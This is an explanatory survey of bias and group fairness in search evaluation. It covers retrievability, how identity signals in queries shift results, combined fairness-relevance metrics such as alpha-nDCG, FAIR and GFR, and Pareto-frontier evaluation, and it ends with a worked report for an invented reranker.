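This kind of bias is about single documents, but it can also affect groups. If every document is equally retrievable, each group's share of all the places, added up over all the queries, equals its share of the collection. A system can also favour a few documents heavily without favouring any group, as long as those documents are spread proportionally across the groups.

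In earlier work, Wilkie and Azzopardi varied how strongly a system corrects for document length and found that less biased settings tended to perform better, with a moderate correlation for nDCG. Their later experiment qualifies this. They compared the retrievability of relevant and irrelevant documents at many settings, using three news collections and three retrieval methods. In eight of the nine combinations, the settings with higher mean average precision also made relevant documents easier to find than irrelevant ones, and seven of these correlations were significant. The researchers point out that favouring relevant documents probably raises the overall bias, so documents can become less equally retrievable because a system has become better at finding the relevant ones.

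In *The relationship between retrievability bias and retrieval performance*, McLellan (2019) used six TREC collections to test the idea that fairer systems perform better. Retrieval methods with less bias generally performed better. Within a single method, however, the length correction that minimised bias often didn't maximise traditional measures of quality. The best settings for bias and for quality were closer when the quality measure accounted for how long documents take to read and when users stop. McLellan concludes that the idea has merit but doesn't hold universally, partly because retrievability doesn't distinguish a useful preference for relevant documents from harmful bias. Azzopardi supervised this thesis, so it isn't independent confirmation of the earlier results.

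### When the wording of the query changes the results

Most of these studies use neutral queries, but real searchers often reveal something about themselves in how they phrase a question. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the results searchers see. They compared BM25 with five embedding retrievers, including recent models with about eight billion parameters.

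For the political test, they used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair concerned the same story and the same aspect of it, but one leaned left and the other right. The researchers scored each top 10 by its lean:

$$\text{lean}=\frac{\text{right-leaning articles}-\text{left-leaning articles}}{10}$$

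All six retrievers returned more right-leaning results for the right-leaning query in a pair. The average difference in lean ranged from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the effect amounts to one such replacement in every four to nine pairs. A single reader would not notice it, but it was statistically significant for each retriever and also appeared in the top 20.

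Because the two effects are opposite, an audit that pooled left-leaning and right-leaning queries could find no deviation from the random baseline. nDCG would not show the effects either if the relevance labels depended only on the story. A tester would have to compare group counts separately for each kind of query.

The paired queries differ in content, which makes the result harder to interpret. One left-leaning query asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce inequality, while its right-leaning partner asks about lost jobs. An article about lost jobs is a better answer to the second question, whoever published it. Tang and colleagues accept that some sensitivity of this kind is to be expected, but they worry that it may confirm what searchers already believe.

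They checked whether vocabulary alone could explain the difference by scoring how typical each query's words were of one side and removing the part of the gap that followed this score. The gaps for the paired queries mostly remained. They also tested 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. After the same correction, three of the five embedding retrievers still had a significant gap on these questions. The other two, BGE and Qwen3, did not, so differences in topic and vocabulary may account for their results.

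On the Reddit questions, BM25's full top 10 showed almost no gap because off-topic articles filled most of it. But among the articles that two language models judged relevant, BM25's gap was one of the largest, so here too poor retrieval made the list look more balanced than it was.

The second test used health questions in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 4,999 questions in White Mainstream English from a medical website and automatically made three versions of each with features of African American Language. For each version, they checked how high the retriever ranked the doctor's original answer among 112,165 answers. They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the answer comes first, 0.5 when it comes second and so on.

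All six retrievers ranked the answer lower for the African American Language versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on this scale. The automatic rewriting probably exaggerates the effect, because some versions contain odd phrases that speakers are unlikely to use. The researchers therefore compared 647 real questions containing features of African American Language with 659 in White Mainstream English. The gaps ranged from 0.034 to 0.091, and five of the six were significant. On average, the six gaps were about 1.7 times as large as in the paired test. The real questions also differed in subject, so dialect may not be the only cause. Translating the African American Language questions into White Mainstream English before searching did not close the gap.

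This difference, unlike the political one, would show up in searcher-group nDCG, because a query's score falls whenever its only relevant answer moves down the list.

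## One combined score or two separate results

Organisers of evaluation campaigns usually want to rank systems from best to worst, so several have merged relevance and group representation into one score. The formula for any such score determines how much lost relevance a better mix of groups can offset, but the people who publish the score rarely state that amount.

### Four combined scores

α-nDCG gives a relevant result less credit if its category has already appeared. Gao, Ge and Shah (2022), in *FAIR*, write the credit at rank $i$ as

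$$G[i]=\sum_a J(d_i,a)\,(1-\alpha)^{r_{a,i-1}}$$

$J(d_i,a)$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and belongs to category $a$, and $r_{a,i-1}$ is the number of relevant documents from that category at earlier ranks. The tester then discounts the credits by rank, adds them up and divides by the best achievable total, as for nDCG. If α is 0.5 and the categories are women and men, the first relevant argument by a woman gets a credit of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25.

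| Top 4, all relevant | Credits | α-nDCG@4 |
|---|---|---|
| man, woman, man, woman | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| man, man, man, woman | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1 | 0.89 |
| woman, woman, woman, man | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1 | 0.89 |
| four men | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.71 |

If men wrote three-quarters of the relevant arguments, a list of three men and one woman has the same proportions as the pool. It still scores no better than a list of three women and one man, and worse than a list of two men and two women. Lower ranks also barely affect the score. A top 20 that alternates between men and women for the first ten ranks scores 0.99 whether the last ten arguments are all by men or all by women, so a list with 5 women gets the same score as a list with 15.

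The TREC Fair Ranking Track multiplied AWRF by nDCG. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) and *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) define each group's target as the average of its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. If women were the subject of 30% of the relevant articles and made up 50% of the population, their target would be 40%.

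Gao and colleagues' own score, FAIR, divides the credit at each rank by one plus the KL divergence of the list so far:

$$\mathrm{FAIR}=\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,c_i}{\mathrm{IDCG}},\qquad c_i=\frac{G[i]}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,P^*)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that nDCG gives to rank $i$, $P_i$ is the group shares in the first $i$ results, and $P^*$ is the target shares. $G[i]$ can be either the credit from α-nDCG or ordinary relevance.

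Tao, Chen and colleagues, in *Overview of the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, describe a 2023 competition with 28 entries, in which systems searched the web for researchers, films and YouTube content. Their score, GFR (group fairness and relevance), imagines readers who stop once a result satisfies them:

$$\mathrm{GFR@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{stop at } i)\left[w_0\,U(i)+\sum_m w_m\,S_m(i)\right]$$

$U(i)$ is the usefulness of the list to someone who stops at rank $i$. $S_m(i)$ is how closely the group shares in the first $i$ results match the target for one attribute, such as gender. The organisers gave all the terms equal weight.

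The next table shows the four scores for the earlier lists of 20 relevant arguments, with a target of 30% women. All three lists have an nDCG of 1.000. FAIR uses ordinary relevance here. The GFR calculation assumes the highest relevance grade and uses the more gradual of the organisers' two usefulness functions.

| Score | Women first | Women last | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
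| AWRF × nDCG | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| FAIR | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GFR | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

FAIR gives the list without women a higher score than the list that starts with six women, because KL divergence heavily penalises an excess of the minority. FAIR also cannot reach 1 for any list, since the first result always comes from a single group. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their normaliser does not account for this limit.

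GFR gives almost the same score to a ranking with six women at the bottom as to one with no women, because it assumes that readers stop once a result satisfies them, and few reach the bottom. A result with the highest grade satisfies 75% of the readers who see it, so if the first two results have that grade, 94% of readers have stopped by the second. Even if every result has the lower grade, which satisfies 25%, only about 2% of readers reach rank 15.

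### The case for one score

Choosing one system from 28, or tuning a reranker automatically, requires a rule for turning two results into one decision. Gao and colleagues built a reranker that selects each next document using the same balance of relevance and divergence as their score. They argue that measuring relevance and fairness separately treats them as competing goals, although the two sometimes improve together.

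A combined score also gives no credit to a balanced list of irrelevant documents. Twenty off-topic arguments, 14 by men and 6 by women, can match the target perfectly. Their nDCG is 0, so its product with AWRF is also 0, and the other three scores give no credit for irrelevant results either. The news and forum searches in the previous section showed that such lists are a real danger. But printing nDCG beside the group count exposes them just as well, so the main argument for combining the two is convenience.

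### What the single number conceals

Multiplying AWRF by nDCG gives 0.36 for a system that scores 0.9 on AWRF and 0.4 on nDCG, and also for a system that scores 0.6 on both. The first returns a well-mixed list of mostly poor results, while the second is mediocre on both measures, so they need different fixes. Gao and colleagues concede that FAIR can produce such ties too, and call this "an inherent drawback of evaluating with a single integrated metric".

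When one factor barely varies, the product of nDCG and AWRF ranks systems by the other. In the reranker study, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, BM25 has an nDCG of 0.247 and an AWRF of 0.338, which gives a product of 0.083. A second system has an nDCG of 0.765 and an AWRF of 0.336, so its product is 0.257, about three times as high, even though its AWRF is slightly lower. Anyone who sees only the products could think the second system is much fairer.

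Menzner and Leidner write in *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* that multiplying nDCG by AWRF gives relevance and fairness the same weight. This is true only in the sense that the same percentage change in either score has the same effect on the product. The all-male list has an AWRF of 0.83 or 0.59, depending on the distance measure the tester chose, so leaving out every woman lowers the product as much as a 17% loss of nDCG with one measure and a 41% loss with the other.

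Menzner and Leidner's own experiment shows how much the way of combining matters. BiasRank is a news reranker that moves articles with biased language down the list:

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance}+\lambda\cdot(1-\text{bias})$$

One study added 85 Fox News articles to a large Reuters collection, ran 40 queries and had a language model score each article for bias. The scores concern wording rather than the authors' groups, but combining them with relevance raises the same problem.

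Two proposed scores combine relevance and bias. The Linear Re-ranking Impact Score (LRIS) is the percentage fall in bias minus the percentage fall in relevance. The non-linear version (NRIS) is the change in the harmonic mean of relevance and freedom from bias. The table shows the results for a first search with BM25.

| Results scored | λ | Relevance | Bias | LRIS | NRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
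| 40 | 0.50 | −6.7% | −20.3% | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| 40 | 0.75 | −16.2% | −29.8% | 0.136 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −13.3% | −65.6% | 0.523 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −34.4% | −100.0% | 0.656 | 0.100 |

For the 40 results, LRIS is the same at both settings, although one loses more than twice as much relevance as the other. For the top 10, LRIS ranks the setting that loses a third of its relevance above the milder one, while NRIS ranks the milder one higher. Neither formula is wrong, but they weight relevance differently, and a reader who sees the two percentages can apply a different weighting.

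Gao and colleagues also tested optimising a combined score that has no target. On 100 Google queries with two subtopics each, a ranking built to maximise α-nDCG had a worst-case skew of 6.21 in the top 20, against 3.86 for Google's own order. This is weak evidence, because the 6.21 probably comes from a placeholder for an empty group. A skew of 6.21 means 500 times the target share, which is impossible for a group with even one page, since each query has at most 100 pages.

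### Distance from the best available trade-off

Plotting each system's relevance against its representation keeps both results visible. A tester can add the Pareto frontier, the line of combinations for which no possible list improves one measure without making the other worse.

Suppose an issue has hundreds of relevant arguments, but only three are by women, and a tester wants six arguments by women in the top 20. At least three of those six must then be off-topic, and they lower nDCG least when they are placed at the bottom of the list.

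| Women in the top 20 | Best possible nDCG@20 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.935 |
| 6 | 0.901 |

A system that shows three women and has an nDCG of 0.90 is well short of this frontier, because a list with six women could have scored as high. If the issue had 60 relevant arguments by women, the frontier would shrink to a single point with six women and an nDCG of 1.000. A system could then meet the target without losing relevance.

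Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, turned such a plot into a score. Their fairness measures concern how evenly a recommender system spreads its recommendations over individual items, not over groups. The method has four steps:

1. Use the test labels to give every user the most relevant recommendations possible.
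2. Replace the most frequently recommended items with rarer ones, one at a time, and record relevance and fairness after each change. These pairs of scores form the frontier.
3. Choose a reference point on the frontier, such as its midpoint if both measures matter equally.
4. Calculate how far each system's pair of scores is from that point.

In their illustration, system A is the fairest, system B is the most relevant and system C is a compromise.

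| System | Average of the two scores (higher is better) | Distance from the midpoint (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.376 |

A ranks first by the average, but C ranks first by the distance. In tests of 16 system variants on six datasets, the system with the most relevant results was never the fairest. On two of the datasets, though, the frontier was close to perfect scores for most pairs of measures, so the trade-off there came largely from the systems rather than the data.

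The follow-up paper *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) compared the distance with the average more closely. The two gave different winners in 29% of comparisons between real systems and 74% of comparisons between artificial results made to cover the full range of relevance. The average tended to follow whichever measure varied more (fairness for the real systems, relevance for the artificial results), a weakness that the AWRF product shares.

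These percentages count disagreements with the researchers' own score, so they don't show that the average was wrong. The distance also depends on a choice about how to measure it. If the tester adds the horizontal and vertical gaps instead of measuring in a straight line, the systems rank in exactly the same order as they do with the average. The plot requires no such choice, so it is more useful than the distance calculated from it.

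### Harm to authors and harm to readers

A skewed list can harm both the authors it leaves out and the readers who take it as a fair sample. Authors lose an audience when arguments like theirs rarely reach the top 20, even if every searcher is satisfied. Counts and exposure over many queries measure this loss. A reader can get 20 relevant arguments and still come away with a false idea of who holds which opinions. This second harm depends on the contents of the one list the reader sees.

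The two harms can occur separately. Suppose a system shows three women on half the issues and nine on the other half. Women get their expected six places on average, so as a group they lose no places overall, but every reader sees a list with three women too many or too few. The average deviation from the target is 0, the average absolute deviation is 3, and nDCG may be 1.000 for every list.

It is uncertain how much a skewed list affects readers. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 364 people who had mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist. Each person spent at least two minutes with ten search results, five for each side. Only the order varied, and in the most biased version all five results for one side came first. Participants rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after seeing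 the results.

About 70% of participants moved by at least one point, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the orders (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian test, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. Participants did not perceive the biased orders as less diverse.

But the main test used the absolute size of each change, so it could not detect whether people moved towards the side at the top. The researchers later analysed the direction of change in the most biased version. On average, people who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support, and those who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points away from it. The difference had a p-value of 0.01, but the researchers had not planned this test and their threshold for the planned tests was 0.006, so the result is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than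 evidence of an effect.

Which results people read may matter more than the order they appear in. Participants who clicked a larger share of supporting results tended to move further towards support (r = 0.34). This analysis was also unplanned, and participants chose their own clicks, so it doesn't establish cause. It does fit earlier experiments, reviewed by Draws and colleagues, in which readers tended to move towards the side with a majority of the results on the first page.

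None of these experiments varied the authors' gender or age. If women and men make similar arguments about the retirement age, a list with too few women may still represent opinion on it accurately, but the harm to the authors left out does not depend on what they argue. The risk to readers is clearer when the groups are defined by party or political attitude.

### Objections to reporting group results

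Nothing in Draws and colleagues' results suggests that one missing argument in a list of 20 would change a reader's mind, but repeated losses can matter to authors. If women should have six places on every issue and have five, they lose a sixth of their places, or 62 places over 62 issues. How much that matters depends on how much an author gains from a place, and a job applicant gains much more than a politician with other ways to reach voters. A tester can state in advance how large a deviation would matter, as with the margin for nDCG, and then report the result with its interval.

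Critics can also rightly object that every target is a value judgement. Gao and colleagues leave the choice to a policy maker at the search company. In FairWeb, one target gave a third each to researchers whose biographies used "he", "she" and other pronouns. Another gave equal shares to four bands of the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. An organiser who wanted the most experienced researchers would reject that second target. But three of the four combined scores also contain a target, and α-nDCG rewards an even spread without an explicit one. Combining the results adds a further judgement about how much relevance to give up for better representation. Readers who dislike the target can apply their own to a published count, but not to a score that multiplies the two results together.

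A more serious difficulty is that the labels are sensitive. Many people consider their religion, political attitudes and gender private, and a guess from a name or a text can be both wrong and intrusive. Tao and colleagues labelled gender using only the pronouns in each researcher's official biography, and stated that the labels did not reflect their own view of anyone's gender. Combined scores need the same labels, so this objection applies to any measurement of representation, whether or not it is reported separately. Testers can reduce the risk by using what authors have chosen to publish, allowing "unknown" as an answer and releasing totals instead of labels for each person. Totals can still identify someone if a group has only one or two members on an issue, so it is better to leave those groups out of the published results. For some attributes, it will be right not to collect the labels.

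### A report for one invented system

The table covers two invented rerankers, a new one and the older one it replaces. With the new one, women lose about a sixth of their expected places, yet its AWRF × nDCG, calculated from its average exposure, would be 0.98.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Queries | 62 political issues, one query each, no group named |
| Pool | Relevant arguments only: 210 per issue, 147 by men and 63 by women |
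| Group labels | Gender as stated in authors' public profiles, none missing |
| Target | Shares of the relevant pool: 70% men, 30% women |
| Average counts in the top 20 | 14.65 men, 4.85 women, 0.50 off-topic results |
| Expected counts in a random draw of 19.5 | 13.65 men, 5.85 women |
| Deviation for women | −1.0 (95% interval −1.7 to −0.3) |
| Women's exposure, logarithmic discount | 22%, a gap of −8 points (−12 to −4) |
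| Women's exposure, half of readers stop at each result | 19%, a gap of −11 points (−21 to −1) |
| nDCG@20 | 0.983, against 0.988 for the old system |
| Change in nDCG@20 | −0.005 (90% interval −0.016 to 0.006), within the margin of ±0.02 set in advance |
| Women's nDCG@20 | 0.22, against a random baseline of 0.30 |
| Men's nDCG@20 | 0.77, against a random baseline of 0.70 |

The counts and exposure shares include only relevant results. The intervals for women's count and exposure allow for a correlation of 0.02 between issues. If the issues were independent, the interval for the count would run from −1.5 to −0.5.

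A reader who thinks women should have half the places can compare 4.85 with 9.75 and find a shortfall of 4.9 arguments. The make-up of the pool accounts for 3.9 of that shortfall, and the reranker's choices within the pool account for 1.0.
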